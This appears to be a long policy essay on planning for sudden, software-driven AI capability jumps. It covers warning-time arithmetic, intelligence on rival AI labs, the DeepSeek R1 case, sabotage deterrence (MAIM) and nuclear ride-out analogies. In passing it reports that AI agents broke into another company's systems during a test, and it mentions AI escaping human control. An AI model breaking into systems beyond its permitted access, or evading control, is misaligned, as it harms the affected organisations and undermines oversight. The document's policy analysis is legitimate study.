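# Designing AI security policy that does not depend on advance warning

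## What it means to plan for an AI breakthrough nobody sees coming

Most planning against a rival's new weapons assumes that somebody will see them coming. Intelligence agencies watch for new factories, test ranges and unusual purchases, and the months or years between the first sighting and the first usable weapon leave time to debate, fund and build a response. That assumption is weaker for artificial intelligence (AI), because a state or company can make an AI system much more capable by finding a better way to train or run it, which may require no new buildings or equipment. A growing number of security writers therefore ask which policies would still protect a country if it learned of such an advance late, or only when it was attacked.

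A software-driven jump is a large gain in AI capability that comes from better algorithms or training methods rather than more chips. Reactor and missile programmes are easier to detect. A reactor programme needs fuel, cooling, a large site and specialised imports, while a missile has to be flown before its builders can trust it, and radars and satellites can record the flight. A software-driven jump can take place in a data centre that a rival already owns, on chips it bought for ordinary business, and the building would look the same in satellite photographs before and after. Outsiders can estimate how much compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) a country has, but it is much harder to learn how well its engineers use it.

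Something close to this has already happened. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a breakthrough in autumn 2024. The established way to improve a model had been to use more computing power to train it. The new method let a model spend more time reasoning before it answered, and performance on many difficult problems jumped at once. The parallel is imperfect in two ways. Longer reasoning still requires chips, though when the model is answering questions rather than during training. And the method was announced publicly, whereas a government with the same result and a military purpose would have had good reason to keep it secret.

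In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, write that other countries would try to keep secret any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage, and that the United States has almost no ability to forecast such breakthroughs. Part of their reasoning is that AI could make long shots much cheaper to try. Half a dozen mathematicians working for a year on a new way to break codes might cost a million dollars and produce one long shot. They roughly estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so a state could afford many failures. The argument holds only for problems where answers are easy to check. Code-breaking is one, and they think the design of shaped charges and the detection of undersea vehicles are too.

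### What a hidden lead might be good for

RAND, a non-profit research organisation with long ties to the US defence department, has done much of the work on the military stakes. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about five problems that might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. A "wonder weapon" might suddenly give its first owner a decisive edge. The balance of power might shift more gradually as armed forces adopt the technology. AI might help non-experts make dangerous weapons. AI systems might become independent actors, possibly beyond human control. The race to build AGI might itself start a war.

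Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike". He asks what Washington would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of humans. Such a system might exploit holes in an enemy's computer defences so well that the first attack completely disabled the enemy's ability to strike back in kind. Deterrence depends on that ability, so an attacker who could destroy it, and a victim who suspected as much, would both have less reason to wait. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the first nation to reach AGI might even gain a way to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that advanced AI will confer a "decisive strategic advantage", the power to destroy a rival's military strength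 without serious losses. Some members of the school think a lead of a few months could be enough if AI progress speeds up sharply near the end.

Nobody has shown that such a wonder weapon can exist. Mitre told an audience in June 2025 that there were no such tools at the time, according to SMA's summary of the talk, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). In the video that accompanies his Senate testimony, he also urges the government to look for potential pathways to a wonder weapon, which suggests that he did not already know of a clear one. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority.

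Sulmeyer (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects on a country. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work through their own secrecy rules, and to gather enough top experts. Sulmeyer argues that AI will ease the shortage of experts, which he considers the tightest constraint. That makes a large cyberattack more plausible but does not make a disarming one likely, because the attacker would still have to trust that it had found every system it needed to disable.

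Mitre's own testimony gives a second reason for caution. He says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. If so, a rival that makes a software-driven jump in March may have gained little from it by June. How reassuring this is depends on the weapon, because retraining an army around AI takes years, while a program that finds flaws in other programs is close to usable as soon as it works.

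### Planning without a forecast

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) use recent American history to argue for planning despite uncertainty. The attacks of September 11 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce the country's commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine wrecked Joe Biden's hope of a "stable and predictable" relationship with Moscow. In each case, they argue, policymakers could see many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the hardest form those forces might take, and so had to improvise. Chorev and Predd want governments to prepare for AI's hard cases whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology.

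The argument is sound as far as it goes, but its examples are all worst cases that came true. A fair test would also count worst cases that governments spent heavily to prepare for but that never happened. The argument supports having a plan ready, which is cheap, much better than it supports buying everything in the plan. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd make the more modest claim that a country that assumes AGI won't arrive risks being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". None of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed, including senior national security leaders, was confident of predicting how things would go.

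The speed of change adds to the difficulty. Pruet and colleagues report that by February 2026, developers had trained the largest models with more than ten billion times the computing used for the largest models of 2010. In the preceding year, AI had begun to forecast world events about as accurately as experts. By then, roughly one person in ten worldwide was using a large AI model, though ChatGPT had not existed four years earlier.

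### Two kinds of warning, two kinds of surprise

Strategic warning is notice, weeks to years ahead, that a rival is gaining a dangerous capability or preparing to use it. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is starting or about to start. With nuclear weapons, a report that a rival is building new missile silos gives strategic warning, and a radar track of missiles in flight gives tactical warning. A software-driven jump in AI capability mainly threatens strategic warning. Network sensors may still catch the first intrusion, but by then a government can only use what it already has.

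Different forms of surprise also call for different preparation. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, define strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 fits the definition because of its timing. Nobody in Washington doubted that such a bomb was possible, but American intelligence had expected it years later. Cold fusion, their hypothetical example, would have been a surprise about what is possible, because it would have overturned physicists' beliefs about the temperatures that fusion needs if it had worked.

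A government can prepare for an AI capability that arrives earlier than expected by having the plan it would need in 2035 ready in 2027. It cannot write a specific plan for a capability that nobody has imagined, so for that it has to rely on protections that help against many threats. AI has already produced breakthroughs much earlier than expected. Generous and colleagues report that the accuracy of the best predictions of the most complex proteins' shapes rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to about 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, predictions would not have reached near-experimental accuracy until the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold reached it within a few years.

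The sources disagree about how likely the world is to be surprised by what is possible. Langan Riekhof and Lin think a new technology is less likely to surprise the world today because information travels and innovation is open. Generous and colleagues stress secrecy and add that AI can explore paths human researchers have not thought of. The first view fits published research but is less reassuring about results that stay inside a laboratory.

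### The race between warning and response

Three lengths of time decide whether a response arrives before the harm. Warning time (W) runs from a government's recognition of a rival's new capability to that capability's first harmful use. Decision time (D) is how long the government takes to agree on a response once it has recognised the problem. Preparation time (L) is how long the chosen response needs before it has effect. A response works only if

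**W ≥ D + L**

In an invented example, a rival's engineers find a method on day 0 that makes their AI far better at breaking into computer systems. The defending government recognises this on day 60, and the first harmful attack comes on day 90, so W is 30 days. Ministers take 20 days (D) to agree on an emergency programme to repair the most exposed systems, and the repairs take another 60 (L). D + L is 80 days, so the repairs finish on day 140, 50 days after the first attack.

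The policies that compete for attention and money act on different parts of this sum, as the same invented case makes plain:

| Policy | What it changes | Effect in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Better intelligence | Raises W | Recognition on day 10 would make W 80 days, just enough |
| Triggers: rules fixed in advance that tie an action to a capability | Cut D | With no time lost on deciding, the fix is still 30 days late |
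| Standing defences: protection that runs at all times | Cut L | If repairs took 10 days, the fix would be ready on day 90 |
| Resilience: the ability to work through an attack and recover | Cuts the harm when the inequality fails | The fix is still 50 days late, but hospitals and banks keep working |
| A lead in compute | Shortens the rival's advantage | The defender matches the new method sooner, though not by day 90 |
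| Red lines: limits that several states agree not to cross | Aim to make the event less likely | If the agreement holds, day 90 never comes |

Combining measures can also work when no single measure is enough. A trigger that removed the 20 days of debate would still leave the fix 30 days late, and halving the repair time would leave it 20 days late. Doing both would finish the fix on time, on day 90.

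In the hardest case, recognition and attack coincide. W is then zero, and the inequality holds only for protection that needs neither a decision nor any preparation, which is why Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, held that defences must work without warning. If the government understands what has hit it only afterwards, W is negative and no response can be in time. The government can then only limit the damage, as in the "rideout" strategy that *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes.

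The formula treats recognition as a single date, but acceptance that a superintelligent system exists may come in stages, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests. The reasoning method of 2024 makes recognition harder, because a model may fail a task with little computing and succeed with more, so testers who stop early will underrate it.

Leaders face the same uncertainty when they have to make decisions. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a policy exercise about a Chinese "moonshot" programme and an American company's request for government help, found that they first had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that leaders hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Some of that argument can take place beforehand.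 *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a memo named after the last weeks before the pandemic became a widespread emergency, urges people in AI policy to write down in detail what they would do if their subject became the most important in the world overnight. Its evidence is thin, but some readers reported that such planning helped in the response to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

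Preparation time varies the most. A software repair may take weeks. Work on the first of the US Navy's Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. No intelligence service can promise ten years' notice of a discovery in software, so work on responses that take this long has to start before there is anything to recognise. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* makes the more general point that a government must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before the crisis comes. Where some preparation can go on while ministers are still deciding, D and L overlap, and the total time is a little shorter than the sum suggests.

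Nearly all of this writing is American and treats China as the rival, but the same inequality applies to every government. China has reason to fear a model that an American laboratory is already using but has not released. Britain has to allow for surprises from either country and has less compute of its own to catch up. Each government must also plan for the possibility that it has misjudged a rival's progress. Mitre warns that what states believe about a rival's AI could matter as much as what the AI can do, and that a misjudgement could set off a pre-emptive move. A government that has cut its decision time will respond faster to an imagined breakthrough as well as to a real one. If the breakthrough is imagined, repairing its own computers costs the government some money and overtime, but attacking the rival's data centres may start a war.

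## The case for better intelligence

Governments that fear surprise usually turn first to their intelligence agencies, with good reason. Earlier intelligence lengthens warning time (W) and helps a government decide where to spend. Suppose a government can afford to strengthen twenty of its two hundred most exposed computer networks this year. If it picks them at random, it has a one in ten chance of covering the network that a rival attacks first. If a spy reports that the rival's engineers are testing a new AI system on the control software of water companies, the government can choose all twenty networks from water companies.

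Some responses depend on advance warning. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba while crews were still building them, so President Kennedy had time to order a naval blockade and negotiate. If he had first heard of the missiles when they were ready to fire, a blockade would have achieved much less. The equivalents for AI might be a private diplomatic confrontation, a crash programme to reproduce the rival's method, or sabotage of the project. None of these helps much once the rival has finished its system and copied it to several places.

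### Traces before the surprise

Better intelligence is worthwhile only if there are warning signs to find, and Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing for the Tech Futures Lab at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argue that there usually are. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts saw a Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Before September 11, legal and cultural barriers kept intelligence agencies and the police from sharing information. For new technologies, they think academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning, and that the hard part is working out which developments matter.

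These examples come from inquiries held after the event, when investigators already knew which evidence to look for. Nobody holds an inquiry into a build-up that led to nothing. The examples show that traces often exist, but they are weaker evidence that a competent analyst would have recognised them at the time.

The paper's framework covers science that is new or arrives early, as well as surprises later in a technology's life. People may put a familiar product to an unexpected use, as soldiers in Ukraine did when they dropped grenades from camera drones. A product may also spread faster than rules can follow, cause harm decades later, or combine with other inventions. A software-driven jump is mainly a case of new or early science, but what a rival does with it could also be a surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin count a surprise as strategic only if policymakers did not expect it, so by their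 standard an agency has failed if its experts knew everything but the minister did not.

One of Langan Riekhof and Lin's remedies is to ask scientists and engineers to work under a rival's constraints and see what they could build. This suits software particularly well. A good American team restricted to the chips that China can buy might rediscover a method that no spy could steal, and would learn roughly how hard it was to find. Citing the investor Warren Buffett's line that "predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does", they also want governments to rehearse their response plans.

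### Could anyone have seen DeepSeek R1 coming?

Langan Riekhof and Lin's main example from AI is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek claimed that R1 compared well with leading Western models, though it had allegedly been developed with a fraction of the money and computing power. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", according to FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the shock partly on officials who rarely talked to AI researchers and partly on a failure of imagination. China watchers assumed that progress required the most advanced chips, and did not consider that engineers without them might write software closely fitted to the chips they had.

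In its summary of the paper, the Hoover Institution makes the bolder claim that R1 "was visible for months" in Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity. The paper gives little support for this, since it cites no DeepSeek paper or patent, and the dated works it cites about the company all appeared after R1. DeepSeek's own releases are a better way to test the claim.

| Date | What DeepSeek made public | What an outsider could reasonably conclude |
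|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A paper on mathematical reasoning, with a training method the company would later use for R1 | The company had capable researchers working on reasoning |
| May 2024 | V2, an open-weight model whose design made it cheaper to train and run | The company was unusually good at saving compute |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of R1, which it claimed matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on hard mathematics tests | A strong Chinese reasoning model was close |
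| Late December 2024 | V3, the model underneath R1, and a report that put its final training run at about $5.6 million | The reasoning model would probably be cheap |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, with its weights | Anyone with enough hardware could check |

An analyst would not have learned much from the February paper. DeepSeek was one of many Chinese groups publishing competent work, and the paper's training method stands out from the others only in hindsight. The evidence was far better by 20 November, when the public could try a Chinese reasoning model on DeepSeek's website only ten weeks after OpenAI had announced its first. A careful analyst could have told a minister that day that China had largely caught up in reasoning, and could have added at the end of December that it had probably done so cheaply. The cost estimate called for some caution, because the $5.6 million figure left out earlier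 research and experiments. The minister would have had two months' notice of the capability and less than four weeks' notice of the cost.

It is unclear what American agencies made of all this, since much of their work is secret. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise*, some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, yet senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Getting leaders to receive and act on knowledge is a separate problem from collecting it. Sources also disagree about whether R1 surprised experts. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that it did not shock most AI researchers, while Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), quotes The Cipher Brief as saying that it surprised many leading American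 developers. If researchers knew what was coming, officials only had to ask them; otherwise, the government needed its own people to read and test Chinese work.

DeepSeek also wanted its work to be seen, and it published its methods, put a preview online and released the weights. A laboratory building a secret military system would do none of that. R1 therefore shows what open sources can reveal about a company that publishes its work, but very little about what they would reveal about a secret program.

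### Looking for an algorithm

An agency assessing foreign AI would still begin with published material, because papers, code and open-weight models describe the method itself. In testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, the policy analyst Tim Fist complained that America's first reaction to DeepSeek rested entirely on the company's own account of what its model could do. He proposed a permanent technical team to predict the abilities of unreleased models from weights, research, code and indirect signals. A halt in publication can also be a signal. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right about the project, but he could not learn from the missing papers how far it had got.

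Job advertisements and the movements of known researchers show what a laboratory is trying to do. If several code-breaking specialists join an AI company in the same month, an agency has reason to look closer, but it cannot tell from the hiring whether their work has succeeded.

Procurement records are good evidence of how much physical compute a rival has, but poor evidence of how good its algorithms are. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a rival with 100,000 chips finds a method ten times as efficient, it has the effective compute of a million chips running the old method, even though its purchases haven't changed. Purchases can also lead analysts to overestimate a rival's progress. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing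 service. He wants agencies to track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data as closely as they track chips and data centres.

A human source inside a laboratory can report things that invoices don't show, such as whether an experiment worked, whether the director has briefed the army, or whether the company has cancelled a planned publication. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that such sources will matter more as AI makes documents and recordings easier to fake, because an agency can test a person's reliability over years and use that person to check what its technical systems collect. However, recruiting takes a long time, and a source in the finance department may not understand an important research result. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones.

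Cyber access comes closest to a direct view of a rival's work. An intruder in a developer's network might read the code, the training logs and the engineers' arguments about both. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, claim that at most companies a spy would need only an unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone. If so, a spy could obtain the method itself, though somebody would still have to run it to learn what it can do. The rival may also plant false files to make its work look less advanced. A victim who discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to watch, to copy the work or to damage it, which is one reason Arnold worries that spying could raise tensions.

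The cheaper methods are most useful for deciding where to use the expensive ones. If a laboratory stops publishing, recruits code-breakers and buys no new chips, those signs prove nothing, but they make it a sensible place to send a scarce human source.

### Using AI to give the warning

Analysts already have more material than they can read, so AI is an obvious tool for getting through it. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) set out a plan for using it, based on a review of three years of research and interviews with British and American officials, academics and people in industry. The joint report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute concerns coups, invasions and similar events rather than rival AI models.

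The forecasting tools they found are more useful over shorter periods. Some rate each country's risk of instability years in advance, but policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Others forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. The most specific ones predict where troops or violence will appear, often a week or less ahead. In April 2025, no system could reliably predict when a crisis would break out. Pruet and colleagues reported expert-level forecasting in 2026, which suggests that this assessment may already be too pessimistic.

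Balakrishnan and colleagues think AI is most promising for tracking signs of rising risk across far more data than analysts can handle, and for laying out the possible consequences immediately after a shock. They compare this to watching the dry wood and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike the match. They also name two obstacles. The first is a lack of data, because major crises are rare and nobody has recorded them consistently. Many existing collections hold at best a few hundred examples, while the plan requires tens of thousands. The second is that individual leaders can be impulsive, deceptive or opportunistic, and even good secret intelligence may not reveal what they intend.

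Their plan has three phases. Britain and the United States would first agree on common standards and fill the gaps in their data, which would include information on leaders' beliefs and biases. They would then build a set of specialised models, and analysts would compare the results. Finally, they would combine the models into a large simulation and run it thousands of times to see the different ways a conflict might start.

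Much less of this carries over to software-driven jumps. There have been many wars and coups to learn from, but only a handful of sudden advances in AI methods, and those had little in common. A model trained on them would mostly learn what the last breakthrough looked like. The second use transfers better. If AI could describe the likely consequences of a rival's new system within hours, ministers might agree on a response sooner. That would shorten decision time (D) even if it added nothing to warning time.

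Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, doubts that AI can prevent strategic surprise at all. He once headed American counterintelligence policy, and he expects the necessary data to be missing, corrupt, legally off limits or restricted by classification rules. In a shorter essay, *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) describes how a political disagreement kept spy planes away from Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that Moscow had not sent offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. A system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake. Brenner adds that rivals, unlike the weather, react to forecasts.

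He does concede that AI will improve short-term political forecasts, and that a few more hours or days of warning are valuable. His argument about an open future also applies more to predicting a leader's decision than to finding a model that already exists in a data centre. Finding the model depends on whether an agency has access to evidence of it, so his point about missing data matters more for that task. The Cuban case supports this point, since the analysts corrected their mistake only after seeing a photograph.

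### Sabotage as a strategy

Some strategies depend completely on intelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe one called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They assume that if only one state had superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks), it could dominate every other state, or lose control of the system and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage a superintelligence project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start one.

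*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of measures that a state could take against a rival's AI project. Spies would first learn what the rival was building. Insiders might then covertly tamper with data, or hackers might disrupt the training, so that the finished model performs poorly. Because training is unpredictable anyway, the victim might blame bad luck. The state could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missile strikes, then wider hostilities, though the paper describes strikes on data centres as probably unnecessary. To keep escalation under control, it recommends that states explain the ladder to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

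Each rung requires accurate knowledge of a project that its owner has strong reasons to hide. The saboteur must know where the work is, how dangerous it is and roughly how much time remains. Nuclear deterrence depended less on intelligence, because a government that promised to retaliate could wait until it had been hit.

RAND researchers raised the main objections to the proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr later restated them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The researchers argued that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They also argued that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in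 the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat might also fail to deter a rival, since a state that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. They feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that a misreading could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a threshold does exist, at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help. They say most projections put the time from that point to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves room to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid.

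The power grid is a poor comparison for AI research because everyone notices a blackout. With the grid, the uncertainty is about how severe the punishment would be, whereas with AI research a rival may not know that anything has happened. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, also treats a clearly communicated red line as a basic part of deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that intelligence is unreliable, but they dispute that talk of sabotage is to blame for the danger. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals for inspection and communication would reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the race would be safe if nobody talked about sabotage, but it leaves open how a government should act before the inspections exist.

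Their answer on credibility is stronger. The most advanced AI projects now need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is weak, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A saboteur may therefore need far fewer than hundreds of missiles. A software-driven jump weakens this answer. If a new method needs little compute, the rival can run it in an ordinary data centre that no foreign agency is watching, and its engineers would still know the method if that data centre were destroyed.

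In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the odds of each step in the scheme, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to strip it of power, 60 percent that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent that Washington would back down. The product is about 25 percent. He thinks an algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China but is unlikely to, because progress has been fairly steady. These are one analyst's guesses, and a reader who expects sudden jumps has reason to lower the first figure.

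An invented example shows how accurate the intelligence would have to be. Suppose analysts examine a thousand suspicious projects, of which twenty are real bids for dominance. They correctly flag 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. That produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about five times in six. For its attacks to be right nine times in ten, the analysts would have to cut the false alarms from 98 to 2 without missing more real projects.

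Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. But he still wants the fullest possible knowledge of foreign AI, which he thinks will eventually matter more than reports on rival armed forces. The analysts in the example are far too inaccurate to guide an attack, but they could already tell a government when to speed up repairs to its own networks.

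## The case for riding out a surprise, on the model of nuclear second-strike forces

A government that cannot count on early warning can try to depend on it less. In the 1950s, nuclear strategists developed a way to do this called ride-out, in which a country prepares to absorb a first strike and still respond, so that it is not forced to decide early. The idea owes much to a study of where the US Air Force should base its bombers.

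### Bombers that needed warning

In the early 1950s the United States relied on the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC) to deter a Soviet attack. Most of them could not reach Soviet targets and return without landing or refuelling on the way, so the Air Force wanted overseas bases and asked RAND how to choose them. Albert Wohlstetter led the work. Bases near the Soviet Union saved fuel and tanker aircraft, but in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) also considered how far each base was from the places where an attack on it could start, and how many bombers the Air Force would probably lose on the ground. In its second base study, in 1956, RAND called the overseas force's vulnerability "the most critical soft spot" of the period.

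Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, roughly estimated that the Soviet Union might deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against bases near its territory as it could at intercontinental range. Its missiles would be more than twice as accurate, and the bases would get very little warning. By then the Air Force had moved many bombers back to the United States and kept the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

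Bombers based in the United States had more warning, because Soviet aircraft would first have to cross a line of radar stations in the Arctic. But they still needed that warning to take off before the attack arrived. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that SAC's planned defences would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade, and it first flew one in August 1957.

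An attacker is deterred by the force that would survive the attack, which Wohlstetter called a "strike-second" capability. Many people believed that survival hardly mattered. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only "an insane adventurer" would attack. Wohlstetter replied by asking how many of the ten would be left. He estimated that even if each bomber had its own site and an extremely strong shelter, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the missiles aimed at it, so the chance that any of the ten would survive was about one in 100,000.

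He also showed why no popular remedy was enough by itself. Spreading bombers across more bases was expensive. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it cost about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender spent at least ten times as much as the attacker. Keeping bombers in the air was also expensive, and in 1956 the average bomber flew for only about 4 percent of the month. Submarines were hard to find, but headquarters might not be able to get orders to them.

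Over the next decade, both superpowers combined several kinds of protection. Scattered concrete silos forced an attacker to aim accurately at each missile, and submarines took other missiles out to sea. Suppose ten submarines are on patrol and the enemy has an even chance of sinking each one at the start of a war. If those chances are independent, the probability of losing all ten is about one in a thousand, and a single survivor could destroy several cities. Such a force does not need warning because it does not have to act before the attack arrives.

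### Launching before the warheads land

A country can also save vulnerable missiles through a policy of launch on warning, which means firing them when its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This costs much less than building submarines. But a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders have only that long to receive the warning, decide whether to believe it and give the order.

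Sensors and computers make mistakes. In November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Long before either incident, Schelling (1960), an economist who had worked at RAND, complained that novelists were more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start.

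Wohlstetter noticed that missiles made this problem worse. The Air Force could send bombers towards their targets on doubtful evidence, with orders to turn back unless they heard otherwise. Nobody could reliably recall a missile, so the decision to fire one needed much clearer evidence and would take longer.

A force that must launch on warning has to fit decision time (D) and preparation time (L) inside a warning time (W) of minutes. A government whose force can ride out the attack has no such deadline and can spend a week finding out what happened. Riding out the attack does not protect cities from the first strike. Wohlstetter knew of no dependable way to avoid enormous damage from a surprise nuclear attack, and he wanted a force that could survive one mainly because it would give an attacker a strong reason not to strike.

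He compared the alternative to a gun duel in a Western. If each side can destroy the other's weapons by shooting first, waiting is extremely risky for both. The AI equivalent of launch on warning would be a government bombing a rival's data centres, or giving its own untested system control of weapons, as soon as it hears of a breakthrough.

### RAND's strategy for AI

Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid that kind of pressure. Their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, is meant to deter wars fuelled by AI without disrupting American technological progress. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing military uses of AI. They would put avoiding disaster first, whatever course the technology takes, and leave future leaders as many options as possible. They do not propose a way to win the race to AGI or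 slow it down.

In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the AI race to shooting the rapids, because surviving the trip is a large part of the contest and the government can steer only a little and cannot see far ahead. He says that he and Frelinger use "rideout" more loosely than nuclear strategists did. In nuclear strategy, the term described a crisis in which a country did not have to answer an attack at once. Mueller and Frelinger apply it to a transition lasting years, which they compare to the change between the 1950s, when surprise attack was a constant fear, and the late 1960s, when neither superpower expected the other to be able to disarm it. Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, says survivable forces made the system more forgiving of mistakes, because leaders could leave a decision until the next day.

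Mueller covers the pressure for early attack in more detail in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He focuses mainly on preventive attack, in which a country that fears falling behind tries to stop its rival's AI work by force, hacking, sabotage or assassination. A government can discourage such an attack by making it likely to fail, by threatening to punish it, or by making peace more attractive. Protection, such as backing up a data centre, has an advantage over threats because it does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. But the country has to pay for protection in advance and has many things to protect, and the attacker can look for whatever it has missed.

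The three approaches work on different parts of an attacker's calculation. Leaving aside what happens if it does nothing, an attacker expects to gain only if

**p × G > C**

where p is the chance of success, G is the value of success and C is the cost of trying, including any punishment. Suppose that delaying a rival's project is worth $10 billion. A missile raid that costs $1 billion makes sense only if it has more than a 10 percent chance of working, so defences that cut the chance from 50 percent to 5 percent should deter it. A hacking attempt that costs $1 million makes sense if it works more than once in ten thousand tries. Mueller makes the same point without the figures: if an attack is nearly free, even a tiny chance of success may be enough to invite it. Against cheap attacks, protection therefore has to come with some prospect of punishment, and punishment requires knowing who was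 responsible.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses a related method to model the AI race as a game between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate. In the simplest version, however, each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding wonder weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the game less stable, while shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could create conditions for cooperation. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns, and ride-out can be understood as an attempt to change those payoffs. If sabotage usually fails and the saboteur suffers for it, leaving the rival alone may become the better choice.

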